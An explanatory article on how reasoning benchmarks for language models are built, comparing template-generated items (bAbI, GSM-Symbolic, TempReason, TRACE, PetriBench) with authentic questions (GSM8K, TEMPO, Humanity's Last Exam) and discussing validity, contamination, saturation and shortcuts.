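# How reasoning benchmarks for language models are built: template-generated and authentic questions, and what each measures

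## What a reasoning benchmark is and where its questions come from

A reasoning benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to judge how well a language model draws conclusions. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and these scores influence decisions about deployment, investment and regulation.

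Each question, together with its correct answer, is an item, and the correct answers form the answer key. A scoring rule compares the model's output with the key, most often by exact matching, so if the key has 6, only an output of 6 earns a point. The score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right. A person then has to infer what the score shows about the model's ability, for example that a model that answered 92% of the questions correctly is good at multi-step reasoning.

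### One word problem, several abilities

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of grade-school mathematics. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that human writers composed GSM8K's 8,500 problems, 1,000 of which form the test set. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all.

In one problem, Beth bakes "4, 2 dozen batches" of cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. The task is to find how many cookies each person gets. Four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

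The construct, or the ability the benchmark's builders want to measure, is multi-step reasoning, which here means working out which quantities to combine and in what order. But the solver also has to read a clumsy phrase correctly (it does not mean 4.2 dozen), do three calculations without error, and know that a dozen is twelve, which the problem doesn't state. The scoring rule gives a zero for any wrong answer, whether the model failed to convert dozens into cookies and answered one half, or planned the steps correctly and made a mistake in the division.

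Cobbe and colleagues were aware of this, and gave their models a calculator during testing because the models made so many arithmetic mistakes. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, object that the calculator is then part of one laboratory's set-up, not the benchmark, so two laboratories can get different scores even if their models reason equally well. They suggest letting the model answer with an expression such as 4 × 2 × 12 / 16, which the scoring program would evaluate.

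The way a model is set up to answer can greatly affect its score. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give its final answer without writing out the steps first, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% on the same kind of problem. Scores can also overstate how well a model reasons, because some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and checking only the final number cannot catch them.

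### From a score to a claim

Construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect the construct they are meant to measure and not something else. The idea comes from psychological testing, where it arose because traits like extroversion can't be measured directly, as height can. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, illustrates it with online puzzle games that rank players by speed, since a sudoku race is a poor way to find out who is smarter.

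According to *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), whether olympiad mathematics tests reasoning depends on whether solving such problems captures all the components of reasoning, and only those. A benchmark of pure arithmetic puzzles fails the first condition because it leaves out most of reasoning, and one full of obscure vocabulary fails the second because it also tests knowledge of words.

Researchers can also look for evidence in the pattern of scores across benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should rank models in roughly the same way (convergent validity), and that their agreement should be partly specific to mathematics (discriminant validity). If all benchmarks correlate equally with one another, the scores may reflect only general model quality. Agreement is imperfect evidence, though,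 because two benchmarks that share items or a flaw will agree for that reason alone.

An item's difficulty is how often a given group of models or people gets it wrong, so it changes with the group. Difficulty is separate from validity. Suppose a solver is told that every book in the house is in the blue box and that the atlas is a book in the house, then asked whether the atlas is in the blue box. Any recent model will get this right, but the item is still a valid test of one-step deduction because answering correctly requires that deduction and very little else. If the answer key wrongly lists "no", the item becomes extremely hard, since every competent solver is marked wrong, but it no longer measures deduction or anything else.

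Some real benchmarks have broken keys of this sort. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software and automatic tests check the repairs. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models frequently failed had tests that rejected correct repairs. Low scores on such tasks are partly due to faulty scoring, even though they look like a limit of the models.

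A shortcut is a surface pattern in the questions that lets a model find the right answer without the intended reasoning. If every problem containing the word "altogether" requires adding its two numbers, a model can learn to add whenever the word appears. Its score then rises even though the reasoning ability the benchmark is meant to measure has not improved.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of an item. It lists several routes by which this material enters training data: files scraped from the benchmark's own repository, blog posts and teaching materials that preserve a problem's structure, question-and-answer sets used in later stages of training, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher leaderboard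 rank. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), the evaluation of GPT-3 in 2020 flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. Such figures measure overlap with the training data, not how much that overlap raised the model's score. Restricting access to a benchmark does not fully prevent contamination, because its content can still reach a new model through aggregated datasets or through training on another model's outputs.

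Saturation is the state in which the best models score too close together, near the ceiling, to be told apart. Akhtar and colleagues separate it from stagnation, where the best models are equally bunched but nowhere near the ceiling. Their index of saturation starts from the scores of the best model, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n items:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

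S = exp(−R²)

SE is the uncertainty in the gap between the two models' scores, R is the gap divided by SE, and S approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to SE. On a 1,000-item test where the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best scores 95%, SE is about 0.049, R is about 0.41 and S is about 0.85, which counts as high saturation.

In the formula's standard error, Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n instead of the usual n, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. With the usual n, the same two scores give an S of about 0.005, which is very low saturation, and the two models differ significantly at the conventional 95% level. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks against each other than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated. It also doesn't account for how high the scores are. Five models bunched at 30% can have a high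 S, and readers need to check the scores to see that this is stagnation.

Saturation is no disgrace, in any case. If the items are valid, models that all score near the ceiling have mastered the task.

### Where items come from

How exposed a benchmark is to these problems depends heavily on where its items came from. In *SFBench*, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) draw the broadest distinction, between items that builders find in an existing resource and items that people or machines generate. A finer division gives six sources.

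A template is a fixed question pattern with slots for names, numbers or facts, and a rule that computes the answer. For example, the template "NAME bakes A batches of B dozen cookies and shares them equally among C people" has the rule 12 × A × B / C. A program can fill in a template thousands of times, and each filled-in version is called a variant. All variants of a template can be solved with the same steps. Benchmark builders like templates because variants take little effort to produce and have exact answers.

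With a simulator or solver, the builder starts with a formal problem and puts it into words later. For example, a physics program computes where a ball lands, or a logic program works out what follows from a set of formulas, and the output becomes the answer key. DivLogicEval, one of the benchmarks that Costello and colleagues describe, maps propositions in symbolic logic onto question types and then converts them into ordinary language.

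A language model can also write questions from instructions, without a fixed template. This is fast, and the phrasing varies more, but the model's mistakes carry over into the answer key. Builders try to reduce these mistakes by including information from an outside source in the model's instructions.

Paid writers produced GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues, who had workers check one another's answers, estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors. The labour required limits the size of human-written benchmarks. *SFBench* has 197 items, which are claims in materials science written and judged by experts. Costello and colleagues estimate that very large human-made benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, take thousands or tens of thousands of hours to produce.

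Some benchmarks take their questions from existing exams, which come with answer keys. C-Eval contains more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, and AIME 2025 is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Examiners wrote these questions to test people, whose weaknesses differ from those of models. Language models are known to make mistakes when the wording of a question changes slightly, but examiners don't ask the same question in several phrasings.

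The remaining source is questions that people asked for their own purposes. SWE-bench draws on reports that programmers filed on the code-hosting site GitHub because their software was broken. These reports came with no answer key, so the reference answer is the repair that the project later accepted.

Readers cannot tell from the label "human-written" which of these a benchmark used. An authentic question is one that a person composed individually about a real or realistic situation. A naturally occurring question is an authentic question that someone asked because they wanted the answer. The question about Beth's cookies is human-written and authentic, but it is not naturally occurring, because nobody asked it to find out the answer. A person who writes a template writes everything except what fills the blanks, but the template's variants are not authentic questions. A programmer's question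 that a language model has translated or tidied up is still authentic in origin, but its wording is no longer human-written.

Many benchmarks combine authentic material with template-generated questions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built *CorpusQA*, a benchmark in which a model must answer questions over hundreds of documents at once. They collected real financial, educational and property documents and had three language models extract figures from those that were not already structured, keeping a value only when a clear majority of the extractions agreed. People then wrote question templates, such as one for finding all companies whose basic earnings per share exceed their diluted earnings per share, and a language model reworded them for variety. Each question was also translated into a database query, which was run over the extracted figures to produce the answer.

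The benchmark therefore combines real documents, question patterns written by people, partly machine-written wording and computed answers. Lu and colleagues describe the answers as 100% accurate. Their manual check supports the extraction step well. Reviewers checked 1,000 extracted records in each of two domains and initially agreed with 94% and 99% of them, and a second look found the models correct in every disputed case. But a language model also wrote the database queries, and a query that doesn't match the meaning of the question will consistently return a wrong answer.

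*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reverses the division of labour. A language model drafts the templates, a program computes the answers and people review the result. For *HippoCamp* (2026), which tests finding things in one's own computer files, participants and expert annotators wrote most of the questions, based on information a user might plausibly need, and a language model proposed extra ones where coverage was thin. A single label such as "synthetic" or "human-made" doesn't show who chose the situation, who worded the question and what produced the answer.

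### The review of 445 benchmarks

The review by Bean and colleagues is the best evidence of what benchmark builders do. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened the titles and abstracts and left 522 papers, which 29 expert reviewers read, keeping the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. About 18.5% of these were reasoning benchmarks. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its items came from, how it was scored and what the researchers concluded.

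Reuse was common, as 42.6% of the benchmarks took items from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources. A later passage of the paper and the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper both give 38% for benchmarks and exams together, but the combined figure must be at least 42.6% if the first figure is correct. Reuse raises the risk of contamination. It also makes agreement between benchmarks weaker evidence, since some of them agree because they contain the same questions.

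Convenience sampling means using whatever items are easily available. Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied on it exclusively and another 27.0% in part, though elsewhere they give 27.0% as the total. As an example of the harm, they describe an exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a good score predicts little about how well a model handles larger numbers.

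The construct was undefined in 21.8% of the papers, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions given to be contested. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the other papers, a reader cannot tell from the reported results whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

Some of these percentages are more reliable than others. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers. They agreed on whether a paper defined its construct 53.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses, and on the sampling method 37.8% of the time. The review leaves little doubt that definitions and sampling are often poor, but the exact percentages are uncertain. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

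Bean and colleagues do not report what share of the benchmarks in their review use items generated by a program, for example from a template. They do report that 47.5% of the benchmarks generated synthetic examples to increase their size, and that 31.2% used items from language models. The codings they published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, include a separate category for program-generated items. If "synthetic" covers exactly these two categories, at least 16.3% of the benchmarks (47.5% minus 31.2%) and at most 47.5% use program-generated items. Akhtar and colleagues classed 14 of their 60 widely used benchmarks (23%) as templated, which falls inside that range, but they had looked for templated benchmarks to fill out their sample, so their figure is not an estimate of how common templates are.

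## Building questions from templates

A template takes longer to write than a single question, because its author has to decide which details may change, how far, and how the answer depends on them. After that, each new question takes almost no work and comes with its answer. The builder can also change only one feature of a question, which is hard to do with questions that people wrote separately. When old questions leak into training data, the builder can generate new ones within minutes.

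That last advantage is limited, because a model that learned the solution steps from leaked variants can also apply them to fresh ones.

### The bAbI tasks

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the bAbI tasks, an early and widely used set of generated questions about short stories. Questions in existing reading tests often required several skills at once, so a wrong answer did not show which skill was missing. Each of the 20 bAbI tasks aims to test one skill, an approach borrowed from software testing, where a good test checks one piece of behaviour as simply as possible. Task 1 requires one fact from the story, task 2 requires chaining two facts together, and later tasks cover counting, negation, simple deduction, relative size and finding a route.

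The stories come from a small simulated world, like that of a text adventure game. Characters move between places and pick up, drop or hand over objects. Rules prevent a character from picking up something that somebody already holds, dropping something they don't have, or walking to a place that isn't connected to their own. A run might consist of three commands: *joe go playground*, *bob go office*, *joe get football*. A simple grammar turns these into sentences and varies the verbs, so that "get" becomes "picked up", "grabbed" or "took". The program finds the answer to "Where is the football?" by looking up the football's location in the simulated world.

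The narrow tasks were useful for diagnosing failures. Weston and colleagues tested a memory network, which stores a story's sentences and searches for relevant ones. It scored 47% on the yes/no questions of task 6, no better than guessing. They traced the failure to a scoring function that could not consider the question, the fact and the proposed answer together. A version with a nonlinear function scored 100%. They also warned that the tasks should complement real data and cannot replace it. The vocabulary is only about 150 words, and a typical task has four characters, six places and three objects.

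Later critics found that some tasks did not require the skill in their title. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, paired each story and its answer with a random question. A memory network trained on this data still got more than half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks. They also kept the questions and randomised the stories. On task 18, about which objects fit inside which, the model that had only the question scored 91%, against 93% for the model that had both. This is possible only if a given question nearly always has the same answer, regardless of the story.

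Some of their comparisons are less damaging. On task 3, the model without the real question beat the full model by 60% to 39%, but the full model's low score mostly shows that this memory network was bad at the task.

By 2021, models had nearly solved bAbI. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) examined whether those models could combine skills learned from separate tasks. One bAbI task involves tracking an object that a character carries, and another involves working out whom "he" refers to. Tamari and colleagues trained models on such tasks and tested them on stories that needed both skills. Models with and without earlier training on general text had scored above 99% on the original tasks. On the combinations, accuracy fell by 30 to 50% for models with that earlier training and by 50 to 80% for models without it.

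Such tests were hard to build with the original generator, because each task had its own hard-coded script with no setting for difficulty or for mixing skills. Tamari and colleagues rewrote the generator so that a configuration file controls both.

They also compared how different benchmarks rank models. Training on general text brings large gains on SQuAD, a set of questions that crowd workers wrote about passages from articles. On many bAbI tasks, models with and without that training all reach perfect scores, so a researcher using only bAbI would have seen little benefit from it. The new combined tasks ranked models much as SQuAD does, which suggests that the problem was the original selection of tasks, not the simulated world. Researchers still use the original tasks. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) describes their limited vocabulary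 as suitable for systematic evaluation but a possible limit on generalisation.

### From a seed question to a set of items

The work starts with a seed, which can be an existing question or, as in bAbI, a system of rules. Suppose the seed is "Maria buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 3 pencils. How many does she have left?" The builder marks the details that can change, which gives this template:

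NAME buys x boxes of y pencils and gives away z pencils. How many does she have left?

The word "she" already restricts the list of names. Next, the builder sets the ranges, say 2 to 9 for x, 6 to 24 for y and 1 to 5 for z, and writes the answer program, which here is xy − z.

The ranges allow 8 × 19 × 5 = 760 questions, and a list of 20 names would raise that to 15,200. All of them are solved in the same two steps, by multiplying the number of boxes by the pencils in each and then subtracting the pencils given away. The set therefore covers only one kind of reasoning, however many ways the slots combine.

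With these ranges, every answer makes sense, from 2 × 6 − 5 = 7 to 9 × 24 − 1 = 215. Suppose the builder wants larger subtractions and lets z go up to 30. If the program draws x = 2, y = 6 and z = 20, Maria buys 12 pencils and gives away 20, and −8 goes into the answer key. The template is missing the constraint that z must not exceed xy. Only 128 of the 4,560 combinations violate it, just under 3%, so someone who reads ten random items from this template has about a 75% chance of seeing none of them.

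Adding a third step requires another constraint. If Maria shares the remaining pencils equally among 4 friends, the answer is (xy − z) / 4, and with the original ranges only 170 of the 760 combinations give a whole number. Drawing values at random and discarding those that give a fraction is simple, but it changes how often each value appears. For example, z is 4 in 78 of the 170 valid questions (46%), up from 20% before filtering. A builder who wants the values evenly distributed has to check the distribution again after applying the constraints.

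The last steps are to sample the items and check them. A program can test every combination in a template this small and confirm that each answer is a positive whole number. Larger templates have too many combinations, so builders check a random sample. People should also read some items, because an answer check does not detect bad wording. In the pencil template, for example, z = 1 produces "gives away 1 pencils" in 152 of the 760 questions.

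### Slots cut into an existing question

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K's test set into templates. In one question, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. A tube of bouncy balls she bought brings the total to 62, and the solver has to work out that the tube holds 14 balls.

The template has slots for Sophie's name, the relative (nephew, cousin or brother) and all the numbers. The numbers of blocks, stuffed animals and rings can each run from 5 to about 100, the number of balls from 85 to 200, and the total from 100 to 500. The blocks, animals, rings and balls must add up to the total. The answer is the number of balls, so it can never be negative.

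Mirzadeh and colleagues first ran automatic checks to confirm that no original value remained in a template's text, that the original values met its conditions, and that the answer program reproduced the original answer. They then generated 50 variants of each template, 5,000 in all, and read ten random ones per template. Finally, they reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This check should catch many wrong answer keys, but it will miss an impossible question if two models do the same impossible calculation as the answer program.

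The Sophie template also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. Mirzadeh and colleagues report choosing ranges close to the original values so that the variants would test reasoning and not arithmetic. Yet Sophie's original answer and total, 14 and 62, both fall outside the ranges in her template, and every variant has a three-digit total. Most of the models scored lower on the variants than on the original questions. For templates like this one, the larger numbers may have contributed, although the researchers report that models remain accurate at arithmetic across the expanded ranges.

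Mirzadeh and colleagues set the difficulty of a question by adding or removing clauses. In one example, the task is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. Without the clause about the price drop, the solution is a single multiplication and the answer is $36. In a harder version, the rate drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the answer is $24. The hardest version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers the answer to $18. The situation and the final question stay almost the same, but the text gets longer with each clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that a clause does not always add exactly one step of reasoning.

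A companion set, GSM-NoOp, adds irrelevant details to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The small kiwis still count toward the total, so the added detail makes the question longer without changing the number of steps needed to solve it.

### Questions filled from a knowledge base

A question about the real world needs true slot values, whereas a made-up character like Sophie can have any number of toys that the constraints allow. Builders can take true values from a knowledge base, a structured collection of facts. Tan, Ng and Bing (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models*, built their benchmark TempReason from the knowledge base Wikidata.

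They extracted facts that hold for a limited time, each with a subject, a relation, an object, a start and an end. For example, Lionel Messi played for FC Barcelona from 2005 to 2021. They kept ten relations and grouped the facts by subject and relation, so one group holds all of Messi's clubs in order. Because they wanted questions whose answers change with time, they dropped groups with fewer than three facts. They also limited each relation to 2,000 subjects, since Wikidata covers some relations far more heavily than others.

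A program then fills question patterns at three levels. Level 1 questions ask for the date a given number of years and months before or after another date, which requires only the calendar. Level 2 questions ask for a fact that held at a given time, as in "What team did Leo Messi play for in 2010?" Level 3 questions ask for the fact just before or after another one, such as the team Messi joined after Barcelona. The levels differ in the kind of relation the model has to work out, and the number of steps or clauses does not increase from one level to the next.

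The model answers the same question in three settings: with no other text, with the subject's Wikipedia page, and with the group of facts in random order. Comparing the results shows how much its errors come from missing facts and how much from mishandling dates.

Tan and colleagues also used templates to isolate the effect of the year. They took simple patterns such as "What is the year before 2010?" and changed only the period, with 400 questions for each 20-year period. A version of the language model T5, trained on general-knowledge questions, got 47.5% right for 2000 to 2020 but only 17.5% for 1900 to 1920, although the arithmetic is equally easy. But the version of ChatGPT they tested got 99.6% right overall.

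An answer key built this way repeats the knowledge base's mistakes, so if Wikidata has a wrong end date, the key will have wrong answers to some questions. If someone played for two teams in the same month, a question about that month has two correct answers, but a simple lookup may return only one.

### Instances from a solver with a difficulty setting

Other benchmarks use neither real facts nor existing questions. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which generates puzzles about events named A, B, C and so on. It uses Allen's interval algebra, which lists the 13 ways two stretches of time can relate, such as before, overlaps and during. For example, a model might be told that A is after C and B is during C, then asked whether A is after B. The answer is yes, because B ends before C does.

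The program first links the events in a network and then adds relations one at a time, keeping only those consistent with the rest. A solver works out everything that follows from these relations. TRACE then selects pairs of events whose relation the prompt does not state but the solver has narrowed to one possibility, so the model cannot copy the answer from the text. Generating 40 valid networks at a difficulty of 80 took about 800 attempts, which required only computer time.

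Zhou and colleagues define difficulty as

D = n^1.75 × w

where n is the number of events and w is the average weight of the stated relations. The weights run from 0.8 for "equals" to 2.0 for "overlaps" and "during", because they expected relations that involve several inequalities to be harder. They chose the exponent so that the smallest puzzle, with three events and relations of average weight, has a difficulty of about 10 (3^1.75 × 1.46). The form of the prompt stays the same at every level, and the program aims to state a relation for about half of all pairs of events.

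The benchmark has 200 questions at each of six levels. In the table below, the average weight follows from the formula and the average difficulty that Zhou and colleagues measured.

| Difficulty setting | Events | Stated relations | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 45 | 7 | 10 | 1.49 |
| 80 | 10 | 22 | 1.44 |
| 115 | 12 | 33 | 1.48 |
| 150 | 14 | 46 | 1.46 |
| 185 | 16 | 60 | 1.45 |

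The weight hardly changes, so almost all of the added difficulty comes from the number of events. Accuracy falls steadily as the setting rises, with an average correlation of −0.96 across eight models. GPT-5-mini, for example, drops from 93.5% to 72.5%, counting only correct answers with valid steps. This is good evidence that puzzles with more events are harder for these models, but it barely tests whether "overlaps" is harder than "before". It also doesn't separate the effect of more reasoning from that of a longer prompt, since the number of stated relations rises from 2 to 60.

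*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) has separate settings for the reasoning a question requires and the irrelevant material around it. Its questions are about Petri nets, diagrams of systems in which many things happen at once. A net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. A transition can fire when its input places hold enough tokens, and firing removes those tokens and adds tokens to its output places. If place p0 starts with two tokens and place p1 with none, a transition that takes one token from p0 and puts two in p1 can fire twice, leaving four tokens in p1.

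In one of the six tasks, the model must decide whether the system can reach a deadlock, a state in which nothing can fire. In another, it must find the fewest firings that bring a place up to a given number of tokens.

For most tasks, the program builds each net around a known answer. In a deadlock question, for example, several processes each need two shared resources. They can all get stuck if each can hold one resource while waiting for one held by the next process in a circle. No such circle can form if every process takes its resources in the same fixed order. Koussios and colleagues also check the answers with a Petri net solver. One task, counting the states a net can reach within three firings, has no built-in answer, so the solver computes it.

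The first setting, causal depth, controls how much of the net determines the answer. The second, the distractor factor, controls how much extra structure the program adds without changing the answer. The extra parts connect to the rest of the net, so a model cannot set them aside as a separate piece. Easy deadlock questions have a depth of 4 or 5 and no distractors, while hard ones have a depth of 12 or 13 and a distractor factor of 0.8. The task, prompt format and other generation parameters stay constant, but the average prompt more than triples in length from easy to hard. The state-counting task has no distractor setting, because any extra part that can fire may change the count.

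The settings clearly affect scores. With its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 96.4% on easy questions, 90.9% on medium and 77.8% on hard. For most tasks, though, the published levels raise depth and distractors together, so these scores do not show which caused the drop. To find out, Koussios and colleagues varied the two separately, with 50 questions for each combination. On deadlock questions, distractors had a much larger effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash than on GPT-5.6 Sol. On the fewest-firings task, distractors affected Gemini far less, and depth mattered most. With so few questions per combination, small differences could be due to chance, but these large ones probably are not.

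### How templates go wrong

Some template faults produce unrealistic questions with correct answers. The ranges in the Sophie template allow a tower of 95 stacking rings and a tube of 190 bouncy balls, where the original question had 9 and 14. The subtraction is still correct, so these questions will pass an automatic check of the answers, and only someone who reads them will notice that the quantities are unrealistic for such toys.

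Repeated wording is another fault. Kaushik and Lipton contrast bAbI's vocabulary of 150 words with the nearly 120,000 in a benchmark made from CNN news articles. Benchmarks that start from formal logic have a similar problem. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) discuss RuleTaker and ProofWriter, whose generated sentences include "Big people are rough". They see a trade-off between fine control over the complexity of the inferences and authentic language. Zhou and colleagues accept the same trade-off in TRACE, which lacks the ambiguity and noise of real communication.

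Benchmark builders can check whether a model depends on a question's wording by paraphrasing it. When Tamari and colleagues did this, T5 answered certain types of question correctly but systematically failed on equivalent paraphrases.

Shortcuts are more serious, and they often arise from how a program samples its items. Tan and colleagues found one in TempLAMA, an earlier benchmark about facts that change over time. For 70.69% of its questions, the correct answer was the most frequent answer for that person or organisation, so a model could do well while ignoring the date. TempReason has as many level 2 questions as facts, so a ten-year job gets no more questions than a one-year job.

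Yes/no questions carry a similar risk. For each pair of events, TRACE can produce 13 questions, one per relation, and the answer to only one is yes. If a builder sampled evenly from these questions, a model that always answered no would score 92%. Even when yes and no answers are equally common, guessing inflates the score, so Zhou and colleagues also check each step of a model's reasoning. One mid-sized model reached the right answer through faulty steps on 28% of the questions.

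Questions built from real text can also contain shortcuts. In the Children's Book Test, models read a passage from a real book and fill in a word missing from the next sentence. When the word was a verb, Kaushik and Lipton's memory network did slightly better without the passage (55.7%) than with it (52.5%).

Koussios and colleagues tested their own benchmark for shortcuts by trying to predict its answers from surface counts alone. For each net, they recorded the number of places, transitions, connections and starting tokens, along with a few similar figures. For tasks with a numerical answer, they also included the numbers given in the question. They fitted a simple linear model for each task and measured its accuracy on questions not used in the fitting. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was than a trivial baseline, such as always giving the same answer.

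| Task | Gain over the baseline (points) |
|---|---|
| Can token counts grow without limit? | −3.83 |
| Can the system reach a deadlock? | −4.83 |
| Can a given transition never fire? | +4.00 |
| Can a given transition always fire again later? | +2.50 |
| How many states are reachable? | +0.08 |
| What is the fewest number of firings? | +1.08 |

The linear model did worse than the baseline on two tasks, and its largest gain on any task was four points. That task has 600 questions, so four points is about two standard errors. The questions may contain a weak cue, but not one strong enough to let a model score well without reasoning.

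The test covers only the most obvious shortcuts. For the first two tasks in the table, the generator gives nets with opposite answers similar sizes, so the poor predictions mainly confirm that this matching worked. A linear model on total counts also can't detect a pattern in how the parts connect that gives away the answer. A stricter test, closer to Kaushik and Lipton's, would give a more flexible model too little of each net to work out the answer, and measure whether it could still predict it.

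## Collecting authentic questions

Someone has to check authentic questions one by one, because each has its own wording, answer and mistakes, so most of the work comes after the questions are written. A fault in a template appears in all of its variants, so a builder can repair hundreds of items at once by fixing it.

### From a source to a scored item

After choosing a source, the builder needs a rule for selecting questions, preferably written before any model has attempted them. *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from 13 sites of Stack Exchange, a network of public question-and-answer forums. Seven graduate students read posts from newest to oldest and kept those that required reasoning about time, such as comparing two periods. Each post also needed an answer that the asker had accepted or that had more than ten votes. The students dropped posts for which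 they found no document with relevant evidence. This left 1,730 questions.

Such a rule removes forum questions that nobody could answer well. A site's traffic also affects how many questions it contributes. The history site supplied 801 and the site for the cryptocurrency IOTA only 10. Abdallah and colleagues average their headline scores over the 13 sites, so one IOTA question has about 80 times the weight of one history question.

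Next, the builder decides how much to reword the questions. *TEMPO* uses each post's title and full text as the question, which averages about 300 words. Real askers include irrelevant background and leave things vague, so part of the solver's job is to work out what matters. A builder who cuts the post down to the relevant facts does that part for the solver. Some changes are hard to avoid, such as adding a date the asker took for granted. Keeping the original next to the edited version lets others judge the effect of these changes.

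A collected question needs an answer key if the benchmark scores answers. *TEMPO* tests whether a search system finds the right documents, so it needs a list of relevant documents instead. The answer that the asker accepted isn't enough for a key, because accepting it shows only that the asker was satisfied, and the asker didn't know the answer. Experts can provide a better key. For the materials-science claims in *SFBench*, Costello and colleagues had experts rate each claim's feasibility from −2 to 2 and explain the rating, which lets another expert find the exact step they disagree with. Costello and colleagues also argue that such a key needs a date, since a new technology can make an infeasible claim feasible.

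A second person should then check the key, ideally by solving the item before seeing the listed answer. Builders often report how well two checkers agree as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the checkers agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 90% of yes/no judgements and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.8. Two experts judged whether the documents listed for 200 randomly chosen *TEMPO* questions were relevant, and reached a κ of 0.85. A high κ doesn't prove that the judgements are correct, because two people can make the same mistake.

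Finally, the builder records how people score on the questions. Their scores show whether the questions are solvable and give a reference point for the models' scores, but only if readers know who the people were. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) criticise True Detective, an earlier set of mystery puzzles, because its human accuracy of 40% to 60% comes from a puzzle website's statistics, with no information about how many people tried the puzzles or who they were. This makes GPT-4's 38% on the same puzzles hard to interpret.

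### Four sources compared

| Source | Cost | Builder's control | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid writers | Wages for writing and checking each item | High: the builder can prescribe topic, length and number of steps | Slips and contradictions |
| Existing exams | Low, since the key comes with the questions | Low: examiners chose the content for human candidates | Questions and answers already in training data |
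| Commissioned experts | High | Moderate: the builder sets conditions and the experts choose the content | Few people can check the answers |
| Forums and users | Low to find, high to turn into items | High over selection, low over content | Vague questions without a reliable key |

GSM8K, the main example of a benchmark written by paid writers, is now mostly of historical interest. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), leading models scored about 95% on it by early 2025, and some developers had stopped reporting scores on it for new models.

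Paid writers also follow instructions in the quickest way available. For SQuAD 2.0, they had to write questions that a given passage does not answer. One worker apparently changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question, which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

Exams are the easiest source of authentic questions. LogiQA uses questions from Chinese civil service and law school exams, translated into English, and MedQA uses questions from medical licensing exams. Benchmark builders get professionally written questions but have to accept the examiners' choices, including numbers picked for easy hand calculation.

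Forums are a source of naturally occurring questions, and WhatIfBench, a benchmark of hypothetical questions, draws on them. But public forums also show the answers, so a model may have been trained on both.

### Questions written to defeat models

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known benchmark of commissioned expert questions. Its 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects, and 41% are in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions contributed. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

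Contributors had to write questions that a web search would not answer, and supply a short, checkable answer and a detailed solution for each. Several leading models attempted each question before submission. A question went forward only if the models failed it or, if it was multiple-choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test. After reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements, about 6,000 candidates remained. Organisers and expert reviewers approved a public set from these and a private set, which they hold back to detect models fitted to the public questions.

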